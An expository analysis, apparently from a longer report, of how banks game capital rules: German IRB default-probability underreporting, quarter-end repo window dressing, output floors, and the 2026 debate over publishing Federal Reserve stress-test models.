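The German comparison of loans within each bank removes the effect of any method the bank applied to all its loans. A bank that smoothed only its IRB estimates could still create a gap between its IRB loans and its other loans. But smoothed estimates reflect a long-run average, so they should have been too high in the recovery, when the IRB estimates were still too low.

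*Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2026) tested the importance of smoothing in the United States, using PDs that banks reported to the Federal Reserve between 2014 and 2025. The study measured how strongly each bank's estimates moved with the economy and controlled for differences in this sensitivity between banks in the same syndicate. The links between disagreement over PDs and loan terms hardly changed, so differences in smoothing do not seem to be the main source of disagreement.

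### The order in which portfolios moved

German banks proposed the order in which their portfolios would move to IRB, and they had reason to start with the portfolios whose models gave the most optimistic estimates. They could also have favoured models that underestimated PDs for safe firms and overestimated them for risky ones. Such a model could predict the right number of defaults overall and still reduce the capital requirement, because the same change in PD affects the requirement more for safe firms.

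This would be a form of gaming, but it would undermine the claim that the capital rule changed the estimates after approval. Behn and colleagues doubt that it was common, since supervisors required three years of internal use and held back unsatisfactory models. IRB estimates were also too low overall, which balanced errors can only partly explain.

Tests that do not depend on the order give a stronger answer. After controlling for every general difference between a bank's IRB loans and its waiting loans in a given year, the researchers still found that banks underreported more for safe firms. The gap was about 7 percent larger for a firm at the 25th percentile of risk than for one at the 75th. The comparison of loans from before and after the reform does not depend on the order either, because it used only IRB loans. The same is true of the finding that banks with less capital reported lower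 PDs for the same firm.

### Real differences between banks

Banks own different assets, so their average risk weights should differ. A bank that mainly makes well-secured home loans should have a lower average than one that lends to risky companies. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) examined data from more than 100 major banks and found that average risk weights varied considerably. Another exercise collected extra data from 32 international banks on loans to governments, banks and companies.

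Europe Economics' *The Uses (and Abuses) of Modelling Adjustments* (2016) summarises the Committee's work as finding that up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights came from differences in the banks' assets. The remaining quarter or more includes differences in national rules, supervision and modelling, so gaming can explain only part of it. This is a strong argument against treating every low risk weight as suspicious. But comparing banks cannot reveal an error they all share, and differences in their assets don't explain why two banks give the same company different probabilities of default.

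The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a lobby group for banks, commissioned the Europe Economics report while the Basel Committee was considering limits on internal models. Europe Economics, a consultancy, collected figures from 40 European banks on how much model updates had changed their risk-weighted assets in 2014. At Barclays, updates added 11.9 billion pounds to a starting total of 442.5 billion.

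If banks used updates to save capital, those with little capital to spare, low profits or expensive funding should have made more updates that lowered their capital requirements. Europe Economics found no such relation. It also found none in half-yearly data for 11 of the largest banks. On average, updates slightly raised risk-weighted assets relative to a bank's size.

The consultancy concluded that gaming was not common practice but accepted that an individual bank might do it. Its data are too limited to support the general conclusion. The main tests use only 38 banks, and each bank's yearly figure combines updates that raised the requirement with updates that lowered it. The tests also measure spare capital in the same year as the updates, so a bank that had just lowered its risk-weighted assets would already look less constrained.

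Most importantly, the report covered changes to models, while the German errors came mainly from new loans. Leaving out judgement or shifting lending would not show up as a model update. The report is therefore evidence only against underreporting through model changes, and Behn and colleagues' test of existing borrowers supports the same conclusion.

The newer American data are a more serious challenge. Jin and colleagues found that banks with little spare capital did not report lower PDs on average, contrary to what Plosser and Santos found for 2010 to 2013. Jin and colleagues also fitted a simple model of how each bank converted a borrower's profits, debts, size and other observable facts into a PD. On average, these models explained 54 percent of the variation in PDs. In the transport industry, the weight on profitability differed between banks by a factor of about four, and banks' weights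 changed little over time. Lasting differences in method therefore explain much of the disagreement between banks.

Banks also acted on their PD estimates. A bank that was more pessimistic about a loan than the other lenders was more likely to leave it within the next year. This would be surprising if banks produced PDs only for the regulator.

Jin and colleagues found that banks with little spare capital did not report lower PDs on average, which is evidence against gaming. These banks' PDs were also closer to the predictions of simple models based on observable facts. The researchers regard this as evidence against gaming too, because they expected such banks to depart from the models to report less risk. It is weaker evidence, because a bank that left out unfavourable judgement would also stay close to the models. The researchers do not rule out some bias, and the result may reflect changes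 in supervision or bank capital since the earlier studies.

### How much is left for gaming

Gaming probably explains little of the disagreement between banks about individual borrowers. Asset mix, scarce data and differences in method explain much more. Gaming matters more for the average level of the estimates, where random disagreements cancel out.

The best estimate of its effect on that level comes from comparing German loans made to the same firm. If IRB estimates were 22 to 29 percent too low, correcting them would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent for a borrower with the median PD. Applying that increase to the 45.6 billion euros the formula required for all IRB loans gives 5.7 to 8 billion euros, or between a sixth and a quarter of the 34.7 billion shortfall.

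This range could be too high, because estimates on the waiting loans were somewhat too cautious. It could also be too low, because the comparison leaves out firms that borrowed from only one kind of lender, and because banks may have shifted their lending towards firms that their models misjudged. The remaining 27 to 29 billion euros includes any such lending, along with the effects of the recession and of sorting loans by estimates that contain chance errors, but the data cannot show how much each contributed.

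A comparison that uses only IRB loans gives a smaller figure. For the same firm, a bank with a capital ratio 7 percentage points lower than another's would typically report a PD about 13 percent lower. At the median PD, this lowers the capital requirement by about 6 percent. The comparison measures only the extra underreporting at weaker banks and leaves out any underreporting caused by incentives that all IRB banks shared.

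None of these figures measures intent. To separate deliberate omission from an unconscious shift in lending, researchers would need loan officers' notes, records of overrides and the models that banks considered but did not submit, none of which are in the credit register.

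## Are simple rules harder to game than risk models?

Simple capital rules prevent one kind of gaming but not others. If a rule doesn't use a bank's own risk estimates, the bank gains nothing by lowering them. But banks have responded to such rules by choosing riskier assets and by shrinking their balance sheets on reporting dates.

The value-at-risk backtest can serve as a warning against simple checks, because it was a simple check that failed to catch profitable errors. Many economists, however, blamed the complexity of banks' models and called for simpler rules. In Kwak's (2012) summary of their case, a limit on borrowing that ignores risk is easier to monitor and "tougher to game".

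### The dog and the frisbee

The best-known argument for simplicity is Haldane and Madouros's (2012) speech *The dog and the frisbee*. The two Bank of England officials point out that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics if it runs so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. They argue that regulators facing an uncertain world should also rely on a few robust rules of thumb.

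Haldane and Madouros favor simple rules mainly because complex ones need many estimates, and with little data these estimates reflect chance patterns in the past. Basel I ran to 30 pages and used five risk weights, while Basel II ran to 347 pages, and a large bank's models of loans and trading could easily contain several million parameters. A typical credit model relied on 20 to 30 years of data, which is barely one crisis cycle. In Haldane and Madouros's simulation with artificial asset prices, a simple forecasting model beat the correct but more complex one until about 400 years of daily data were available.

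They then tested which capital ratio best predicted failure in the financial crisis, using about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government help. Capital relative to risk-weighted assets did not differ significantly between the banks that failed and those that survived. The leverage ratio, which divides capital by total exposures without weighting them for risk, averaged 1.2 percentage points lower at the banks that failed, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

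Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, the result was reversed, and the risk-weighted ratio predicted the 442 failures while the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros say risk weights may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to estimate. They also note that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets and so made the ratio less informative.

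The second explanation weakens the case for the leverage ratio as a defence against gaming. Before the crisis, most countries did not set a minimum leverage ratio, so most large banks outside the United States had little reason to manage it. Its success as a predictor shows that it was informative when little depended on it. The comparison with risk-weighted ratios was uneven, because those already determined how much capital banks needed and so gave banks more reason to manage them.

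### A flat rule favours the riskiest asset

Haldane and Madouros accept that a leverage ratio may lead banks to take more risk per unit of assets, which they call a classic case of Goodhart's law. Basel I had the same weakness, since its single charge for all company loans favoured the riskier ones. The weakness is greater in a leverage ratio, because it treats a government bond and a loan to a struggling company alike.

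Banks also exploited the boundaries between Basel I's categories. The 1988 accord required no capital for an undrawn credit line with an original maturity of up to one year, so banks offered 364-day lines. They did not have to misstate any risk estimates, because the rule did not use them.

Behn and colleagues studied 1,003 billion euros of unsecured lending in German loan data. At the actual default rates, the IRB formula would have required 80.3 billion euros of capital for these loans. A flat charge of 8 percent would have come to almost exactly the right total, 80.2 billion, if every borrower had been an unrated company with a risk weight of 100 percent.

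The close match is partly luck, because the flat charge is too high for the safest quarter of loans and far too low for the riskiest. The total is also right only for the loans that banks made under IRB. Under a flat charge, they would have had reason to make more of the riskiest loans.

### Which ratio predicted bank failure?

Later tests give the leverage ratio only mixed support. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights. Evidence from 2007-10* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2012) studied 589 banks from 16 countries, 178 of which went bankrupt or went through a public recapitalisation, nationalisation or forced merger between 2007 and 2010. The paper used each bank's leverage ratio and average risk weight to predict which banks would be among the 178, first with data from the end of 2005 and then from the end of 2006.

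| Difference between banks | Change in chance of failure or rescue, 2005 data | Change in chance of failure or rescue, 2006 data |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio 1 point higher | No significant change | 4.0 points lower |
| Average risk weight 10 points higher | 2.4 points higher | 1.3 points higher (weak evidence) |

Risk weights were more informative than the leverage ratio two years before the crisis but less informative one year before it. In countries that adopted Basel II early, risk weights had lost all predictive power by the end of 2006. In the United States, Japan and South Korea, which adopted it later, both measures were informative in both years. The shift also appeared among banks with below-average capital but not among better-capitalized banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that risk weights are useful in normal times but that weak banks manipulate them as a crisis approaches.

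The dates make this conclusion doubtful. By the study's timetable, the early adopters did not require full implementation of the model-based approaches until the end of 2007, so few of the risk weights that banks reported a year earlier can have come from approved models. Banks may have been moving into assets with low weights in preparation, but that is a different kind of gaming. The 2005 data also look unreliable, because the average risk weight in the sample doubles from 30 to 60 percent in one year, while the study's quarterly data for listed banks show no such jump.

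The study also found, contrary to Haldane and Madouros, that neither the leverage ratio nor the average risk weight predicted failure among banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang (2016) studied 417 bank failures between 2008 and 2012 and, like Haldane and Madouros, found that the leverage ratio did better for large banks. Yang also found that both ratios mattered for smaller banks. The leverage ratio is probably at least a useful second measure for large banks, but these studies cannot show how well it predicts failure once banks everywhere have to meet it.

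### Smaller on the last day of the quarter

After regulators began using the leverage ratio, some banks improved it for a few days at a time. Basel III set a minimum of 3 percent, and according to BIS's *The financial sector* (2018), banks had to disclose the ratio from 2015. Where the rules measured only the balance sheet on the last day of each quarter, banks could shrink their balance sheets before that day and expand them again afterwards.

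The easiest way for a bank to raise its reported leverage ratio is to reduce its repo, a form of short-term secured borrowing, just before the quarter ends. In a repo, the bank sells government bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The bonds stay on its balance sheet and the cash is added, so total exposures rise. Suppose a bank has 30 billion euros of capital and 1,000 billion of exposures, which gives it a leverage ratio of 3 percent. If it lets 60 billion of repo expire before the end of the quarter, its reported ratio rises to 3.19 percent. It can borrow the money again the day after the quarter ends.

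Bassi, Behn and colleagues, in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, measured this in daily transaction data for 36 large euro area banks from September 2016 to June 2021. The banks reduced the repo on their balance sheets by about 12.5 percent (66 billion euros) before the end of a quarter and by up to 25 percent (132 billion euros) before the end of a year.

The timing of the cuts is strong evidence of their purpose. Banks began cutting two-week repos ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, one-week repos five or six days before it, and overnight repos only in the last two days. In each case, they started when a new contract would still be open on the reporting date. Repo rates fell at the same time, which suggests that banks wanted to borrow less, since a shortage of lenders would have pushed rates up.

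Banks with more to gain from cutting their repo at the end of a quarter made larger cuts. The average bank cut 1.8 billion euros, and banks with leverage ratios in the lower half of the sample cut 1.7 billion euros more than those in the upper half. Differences in risk-weighted capital ratios did not matter, as one would expect if the leverage ratio was the target. The world's most systemically important banks made especially large cuts at the end of the year. They had a further motive then, because regulators use year-end figures to set an extra capital requirement for them.

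Banks did the same in dollar markets. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) found that non-US banks with fairly low capital ratios took an average of $170 billion out of one large part of the American repo market before each quarter-end, more than twice the fall in this market during the financial crisis. Euro area banks' year-end cut grew from $35 billion to $145 billion in the two years to the end of 2017, according to BIS figures in BloombergQuint's *European Banks Exploit a Weakness to Cut $145 Billion in Trades*.

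The leverage ratio has a one-line formula and almost no parameters for a bank to adjust. Banks still gamed it, because the measurement date was public and the measured quantity was easy to change for a few days. European banks exploited the same weakness by briefly reducing their risk-weighted assets before stress tests.

### What daily averages changed

A regulator can remove most of the benefit by averaging exposure over the whole quarter. If the bank in the example unwinds 60 billion euros of repo for two of about 63 trading days, its average exposure falls by only 1.9 billion and its leverage ratio rises from 3.00 to 3.01 percent. To improve the average noticeably, the bank has to stay smaller for much longer, which is close to what the rule is meant to achieve.

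American and British banks report most parts of the ratio as daily averages, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics. Britain switched from monthly to daily averages in January 2017. *Repo Market Functioning* (Kotidis and van Horen, 2018) used this switch to study the effect of a tighter rule. The switch affected four of the 16 dealers in the repo market for British government bonds, so the paper could compare how affected and unaffected dealers treated the same client.

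After the change, the four affected dealers accepted 27 percent less repo from their clients on average, while the other dealers accepted 14 percent more. The affected dealers mostly withdrew from small clients and kept serving large ones, who brought them other business. Without other dealers, small clients would have been able to place 32 percent less cash, a drop of 2.9 billion pounds. Foreign dealers took over part of this business, and the unaffected dealers' share of the small-client market rose from 39 to 49 percent.

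The study measures the volume of repo that dealers accepted, so it is only indirect evidence that window dressing fell. But its results suggest that the old requirement was weaker than it looked, because dealers would not have cut back if they had already been meeting it every day. A leverage ratio makes low-risk, low-margin business expensive, and after the rule change banks could no longer avoid that expense by shrinking at the end of each month. Kotidis and van Horen warn that foreign dealers may be less dependable in a crisis.

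Banks in the euro area had an incentive to window-dress for longer. The Basel Committee recommended in 2019 that banks disclose leverage ratios based on quarterly averages, but the ECB still found large year-end falls in repo, sometimes of more than 20 percent, at 23 large European banks between 2014 and 2023. Haldane and Madouros note that long before Basel, from 1869, American banks had to report their balance sheets on surprise dates to prevent window dressing.

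### Simple limits on complex models

A simple rule can also limit what a bank gains from its model. The economist Jürg Blum showed in 2008 that a leverage ratio can make banks report risk more truthfully, and Mariathasan and Merrouche used this argument to support the Basel III leverage requirement. Suppose a bank should have 6 billion euros of capital but would need only 2 billion if it reported low risk. A leverage ratio that requires 3 billion reduces the saving from 4 billion to 3 billion. The bank also has more of its own money to lose if the supervisor later discovers the true risk.

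Basel III applies similar limits to the inputs of credit-risk models. It raises the minimum PD from 0.03 to 0.05 percent. For an unsecured corporate loan with a loss given default (LGD) of 45 percent and a maturity of 2.5 years, this lifts the lowest possible risk weight from 14.44 to 19.65 percent, which adds 42 cents of capital per 100 euros. Banks that estimate their own LGD must now also use at least 25 percent for unsecured corporate loans. If a bank's model produces 15 percent, this minimum raises its capital requirement by two thirds.

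The PD minimum would have corrected little of the German errors. Defaults among the safest loans were about nine times as frequent as banks had reported, and raising only the very lowest estimates would close a small part of this gap. The same reform also lowered the supervisory LGD for non-financial companies, so a bank that uses this value now needs 26 cents less capital per 100 euros on a loan with a PD of 0.1 percent.

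### An example of the output floor

The output floor limits the final result instead of the inputs. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets with its approved models and again under the standardised approach. It must then use the modelled total or 72.5 percent of the standardised total, whichever is higher.

Suppose a bank has 100 billion euros of loans to unrated companies. These loans count as 50 billion euros of risk-weighted assets under its own models and 100 billion under the standardised approach. Its other assets count as 60 billion under both. The standardised total is 160 billion, so the floor, at 72.5 percent of that, is 116 billion. The modelled total is 110 billion, so the bank must use the floor instead, which adds 480 million euros to its 8 percent capital requirement.

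| Case | Modelled total, € billion | Floor, € billion | Capital required, € billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 110 | 116 | 9.28 |
| Bank lowers its PDs further | 100 | 116 | 9.28 |
| Bank replaces €5 billion of safe loans with riskier ones | 113 | 116 | 9.28 |
| Bank reports more cautious PDs | 120 | 116 | 9.60 |

The second row shows the benefit of the floor. Once the floor binds, the bank saves nothing by lowering its estimates further. The third row shows how the floor brings back the weakness of Basel I. The bank replaces loans that have a PD of 0.1 percent with loans that have a PD of 1 percent, and its requirement does not change. It could replace about 9.6 billion euros of loans this way before its modelled total reached the floor. In the last row, the bank's cautious estimates keep it above the floor, so it can still save 320 million euros by lowering them until it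 reaches the floor.

Under the same assumption that every borrower was an unrated company, the floor would have required 58.2 billion euros of capital for the German loans. This is 12.6 billion more than the banks' estimates required and would have closed just over a third of the 34.7 billion shortfall. The actual effect could be smaller because the floor applies to a bank's total, so cautious estimates for other assets can offset low estimates for companies.

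Floors are an old idea. When Basel II began, it had a temporary floor at 80 percent of the Basel I requirement. In 2012, Haldane and Madouros recommended strict floors but warned that floors do little to simplify the rules, since banks must calculate both the floor and the modelled requirement. They also suggested removing the models altogether.

### Checking the models themselves

Supervisors have also tried to make the models more accurate, for example by giving several banks the same portfolio and comparing the capital requirements they report. When Britain's Financial Services Authority did this in 2009, the results varied widely. European supervisors later compared actual risk weights at 89 banks, and Mariathasan and Merrouche report that fundamentals left almost 30 percent of the variation unexplained.

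A benchmark portfolio has every bank assess the same assets, so it is good at finding a bank whose estimates are out of line with the rest, but not an error that all the banks share. It may also encourage banks to move their estimates towards the average, which would put pressure on a bank with accurate but unusually high estimates to lower them.

The ECB's targeted review of internal models was much more intrusive. Between 2016 and 2021, inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks, looking at data, methods and documentation. The ECB reported in 2021 that the review had raised risk-weighted assets by about 275 billion euros, or 12 percent of the total for the models it covered. Banks could keep using their models but had to correct the faults and, in many cases, accept limits or add margins until they did.

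This is the largest measured effect of any of the repairs. The increase does not prove that the banks had been gaming, because supervisors add safety margins for poor data and documentation as well as for low estimates. But its size is plausible for a correction, since it is close to the 12.5 to 17.5 percent that correcting the German estimates would add for a typical borrower. Comparing the requirements with later defaults would be a better test, because a higher requirement is not always more accurate.

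### The rules in late 2026

The output floor has had little effect so far. The EU introduced it at 50 percent in January 2025, raised it to 55 percent in 2026, and plans to reach 70 percent in 2029 and 72.5 percent in 2030. The bank in the example, whose modelled total is 69 percent of its standardised total, would not be affected until 2029. Britain is due to introduce its version at 60 percent in January 2027 and also to reach 72.5 percent in 2030.

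The EU has also let banks' own estimates back into the floor. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may give an unrated company a weight of 65 percent instead of 100 percent if the bank's own PD for the company is no higher than 0.5 percent. With the full 72.5 percent floor, this lowers the minimum capital for such a loan from 5.80 to 3.77 euros per 100 euros. A bank still gains from reporting a PD just under 0.5 percent, even when the floor binds.

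American law is stricter about models. The Collins amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 sets a floor of 100 percent of the standardised requirement for banks that use their own models, so a credit-risk model can only raise a bank's requirement above that level. But in November 2025 American regulators decided to relax the additional leverage requirement for the largest banks, saying it discouraged low-risk business such as trading government bonds.

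In March 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators issued three joint proposals that rescinded a controversial 2023 plan (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). For credit risk, the largest banks would use weights set by regulators and no longer run a second calculation with their own models. An output floor could then matter only for trading risk, where models would remain an option. The proposal has no implementation deadline, which would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get resources to prepare, Bautzer and Wilkes reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026).

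People can still disagree about what the rules measure after the models are removed. Williams (2026) reported in June, in *Banks have 'commitment' issues with the new Basel proposal*, that the proposal might delete part of the long-standing definition of a commitment, and that banks were unsure how to classify large parts of their lending. The 364-day credit lines of Basel I depended on the same kind of definition.

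## Should the examined party know the test in advance?

Publishing a test in advance helps outsiders find its errors, but it also lets the examined banks see which errors they can profit from. Partly for this reason, the Federal Reserve long kept the full details of its stress test models private. On 30 September 2026, it voted 6 to 1 to seek comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). No bank's capital requirement has yet depended on a fully published model, so the evidence on the effects of publication is still indirect.

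### What was private and what is now public

Since 2020, the American test has set part of each tested bank's capital requirement, a stress capital buffer held on top of the ordinary minimum. The buffer equals the projected fall in the bank's CET1 ratio from the start of the severe scenario to its lowest point, plus a year of planned dividends, and is at least 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio falls from 13 to 10 percent and its dividends equal 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5 percent. With $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is $35 billion, and reducing the projected fall by 0.1 percentage points frees $1 billion.

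Banks already knew a good deal about the test. The Federal Reserve announced the final scenarios by 15 February each year, described its methods, and phased in important model changes over two years. It did not publish the complete models, so a bank could not calculate its result exactly.

In December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would open its stress-test models and scenarios to public comment. Trade groups for the large banks sued it the same month, arguing that it should publish both in draft. Governor Michael Barr, its former head of bank supervision, said the announcement was partly a response to the expected lawsuit. The Federal Reserve published the formal proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), in October 2025, with full documentation of the models.

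The final rules largely follow that proposal and a separate one on averaging from April 2025.

| Part of the test | Earlier practice | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Final version only | Draft for public comment every year, then a final version |
| Models | Description of methods every year | Full documentation every year |
| Material model changes | Explanation and a two-year phase-in | Public comment before adoption |
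| Stress capital buffer | Based on the latest test | Based on the average of the two latest tests, from 2028 |

The documentation covers the models' equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, according to 金融界's *美联储拟公开压力测试模型与计算公式，资本缓冲改用近两次测试均值* (2026), a Chinese news report on the plan from shortly before the vote. The documentation also gives the Federal Reserve's reasons for choosing each model, the alternatives it considered and the changes it plans for the following year. Under the proposed timetable, the Federal Reserve would publish the draft scenarios by 15 October of the year before the test and the model documentation by 15 May of the test year.

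Averaging applies to banks that take part in two consecutive tests. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reported that it starts in 2028 so that it uses only models on which the public has commented. The April 2025 proposal would have started averaging with the 2024 and 2025 results.

The Federal Reserve expects the changes to reduce the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half, which is what averaging would do if results in different years were independent. Averaging spreads the reward for gaming over two years without reducing the total. If a bank artificially improves one result by 1 percentage point, its buffer falls by half a point in each of two years instead of by 1 point in one year. A bank that has become riskier also faces only half of the buffer increase at first.

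### The case for publication

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects public comments to make its stress-test models more accurate. In February 2026, the Fed froze banks' stress capital buffers until 2027 while it considered the comments. Bowman said the delay would allow the Fed to "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models" and would make the models fairer and the Fed more accountable, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

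Banks are well placed to find some of these errors. A single model for all banks may overestimate losses on an unusual type of loan. A bank that has made such loans for decades knows their loss record and has good reason to report the mistake. If the model were undisclosed, the bank could see that its projected losses looked too high but not which assumption was responsible.

Supporters also want capital requirements to be predictable. A bank deciding whether to expand its credit card lending needs to know how much capital the new loans will require. The Federal Reserve argued in its proposal that knowing this would help banks plan and could increase the supply of credit. After the vote, two of the main banking trade groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, also said that openness would improve accuracy and allow more careful capital planning.

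The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, rejects the idea that a bank cheats when it responds to a test. It compares capital requirements to flood insurance. When a stretch of coast becomes more likely to flood, insurers should charge more and builders should build less there. Similarly, a bank should hold less of an asset when regulators decide it is riskier and raise the capital charge on it. The Forum adds that ordinary risk weights are already public and that nobody would accept secret changes to tax rules or car safety standards.

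This argument is convincing where the capital charge is accurate. If the test projects high losses on risky property loans and banks make fewer of them, the regulation has worked. But banks respond to the charge whether or not it is accurate. Ordinary risk weights are a mixed precedent for the Forum, because banks used Basel I's published categories to find risky assets with low charges.

### The case against publication

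Barr, who cast the only vote against the final rules, argues that banks will use the published models to find assets whose risk the Federal Reserve underestimates. Suppose the models project that two kinds of loan would each lose 4 percent in a severe recession, but the second kind would actually lose 7 percent and pays more interest. If a bank moves $20 billion from the first kind to the second, its projected losses stay the same, but it would lose $600 million more in a severe recession.

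Banks have also bought temporary protection that would be of little use in a real crisis. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes the "macro hedges" that some banks used in the late 2010s. These short-term contracts would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But once a real downturn began, renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

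Banks bought the hedges while the models were still private, so the hedges are weaker evidence for secrecy than they first appear. To game the test this way, banks only needed to know that the scenario would include a deep recession. With the full models, they could identify more precisely which contracts would most reduce their projected losses.

Barr also expects the comments to push loss estimates down. A bank benefits from pointing out that a model overstates its losses and is hurt by pointing out that the model understates them. Suppose a model overstates losses by $1 billion in each of five places and understates them by $1 billion in each of five others, so the total is correct. If the Federal Reserve fixes only the five errors that banks report, each correction is justified, but the model now understates total losses by $5 billion.

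Public comment also makes models slower to change. Barr points to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, whose stress tests became formulaic before the financial crisis and failed to capture growing risks. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, gives the frozen buffers as a current example, since they leave banks with requirements based on old risks. The freeze is temporary, so it is only limited evidence that the new process will be slow every year.

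If banks can run the Federal Reserve's models, they may spend less on developing their own models. Barr fears a "model monoculture", in which every bank misses the same risks and buys the assets for which the shared models project the smallest losses. American banks' loan portfolios grew more alike after the tests began, even though the Federal Reserve kept its models private.

Disclosure is also hard to reverse. A later board could repeal the rules, but banks would keep what they had learned until the models changed materially. *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) criticizes the Federal Reserve for publishing the details before asking whether publication was a good idea. The Federal Reserve released them almost a year before the final vote.

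### A $115 billion estimate of weaker models

Barr estimated that new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point, or about $115 billion of capital, in the 2024 or 2025 test. That is large compared with the 1.6-point fall in the banks' combined CET1 ratio in the 2026 test, from 12.8 to 11.2 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026).

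The estimate applies different models to the same past tests without any change in what banks own, so it measures how much milder the new models are, not how much banks would game them. Part of the difference arises because operational losses, such as those from fraud or lawsuits, would no longer depend on how bad the economy becomes in the scenario. Barr notes that the Federal Reserve acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate how much this would lower capital.

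The Federal Reserve expected a fourth change, to its model of income before losses, to offset most of the effect. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model relies partly on banks' own estimates of their fees and expenses. Banks would have reason to make these estimates more optimistic, as some did with their probabilities of default. The Federal Reserve still expects the final changes to have no material effect on overall capital requirements. It has asked for comments on a revised model of non-interest income, so the size of the offset is not yet settled.

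### Ten weeks between the draft and the balance sheet

When banks learn the scenario can matter as much as how much they learn. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve published the draft scenarios on 24 October 2025 but used balance sheets from the end of December, so banks had almost ten weeks to adjust. German banks had about as long before the ECB's review in 2013, and during that time they temporarily moved into safer bonds.

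Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook warned in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Cook, 2026) that banks could use such a period to reshuffle their securities and artificially reduce their projected losses. She said that freezing the buffers reduced this concern for 2026. But the Federal Reserve approved the freeze in February, after the balance-sheet date, so some banks may already have adjusted their holdings, even though doing so did not lower their buffers.

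According to KPMG (2025), the October proposal would move the balance-sheet date for later tests from 31 December to 30 September, before the draft scenarios appear. A bank could no longer adapt its holdings to the details of that year's scenario. It could still adapt them to models it had studied in earlier years and to the published rules for designing scenarios.

The final rules add a second safeguard for banks with large trading businesses. These banks will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. A hedge against only one of the shocks will therefore help less.

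### Taking capital out of the test

Barr would instead separate the stress test from capital requirements. Regulation would set the buffers directly, at 2.5 percent for most banks and higher for those with large trading businesses. The Federal Reserve could then keep its models private, since a bank's buffer would no longer depend on them. It could also change them quickly and test several crises each year.

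The main drawback is that capital requirements would reflect each bank's risks less closely. Barr would therefore let the Federal Reserve set individual requirements in exceptional cases, based partly on stress test results. Banks would have less reason to game the test, but they would still have some, because their results could affect these individual requirements and the Federal Reserve would still publish them for investors.

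The Financial Services Forum objects that separating the test from capital requirements could lead to "shadow regulation", in which supervisors use a private test to press banks for more capital without having to justify it. It also points out that the Federal Reserve linked the test to capital in 2020 partly to make the requirements clearer. Cook supports a less drastic option, which is to keep the main test but add exploratory scenarios that do not set capital. The Federal Reserve has already tried this with a scenario of high inflation in a weak economy and another in which large nonbank financial firms fail.

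### When secrecy makes banks too cautious

Neither full secrecy nor full disclosure is always best, according to a model by the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). They assume that banks will game a test if they know the regulator's model. Banks that don't know it may avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing.

Suppose a bank would earn $10 million from a risky but useful investment if the bank passes the test, and lose $30 million if it fails. With a published model, the bank knows the result in advance and makes every profitable investment that passes, including those it knows to be riskier than the model implies. With a private model, it invests only if its chance of passing is above 75 percent. At 70 percent, it would lose $2 million on average, so it does not invest.

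The regulator can respond by making the private test easier. If the chance of passing rises to 80 percent, the bank expects to gain $2 million, so it invests. But an easier test also lets through more bad investments. Leitner and Williams therefore find that some disclosure can be better than complete secrecy, for example when banks are very willing to take risks or when capital shortfalls do little harm.

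Shortfalls at the largest American banks could do a great deal of harm, which favours keeping more of the model private. The strength of the case for revealing more depends on how much useful lending banks avoided under the old system. Banks complained that unpredictable tests made them hold more capital and pay out less to shareholders. Barr sees this extra capital as useful protection in a crisis, while the industry thinks it could support more lending. Leitner and Williams's theory does not determine which effect is larger.

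### How secret were the results?

Stress test results can be predictable even when the models are private. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both. Losses under the different scenarios of the 2014 test were also closely related, so a second scenario added less information than one might expect. The paper suggested using more varied scenarios.

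Some of this stability is natural, because a bank's loans change slowly. It still weakens the case for secrecy, since a bank could often estimate its next result from its last one. However, predicting the losses on an unchanged portfolio is easier than predicting how they would change if the bank bought different assets. A bank needs the second prediction to game the test, and the published equations and coefficients let it make one. Even small changes in projected losses can matter, because each tenth of a point on a bank's buffer costs it money.

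Predictable results are a concern outside the United States too. An article from the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) uses the Bank of England's 2021 test to argue that optimistic assumptions and a preference for reassuring results have made stress tests less informative. It recommends more exploratory tests, including reverse stress tests, which start from a bank's failure and work backward to possible causes.

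### What the next tests could show

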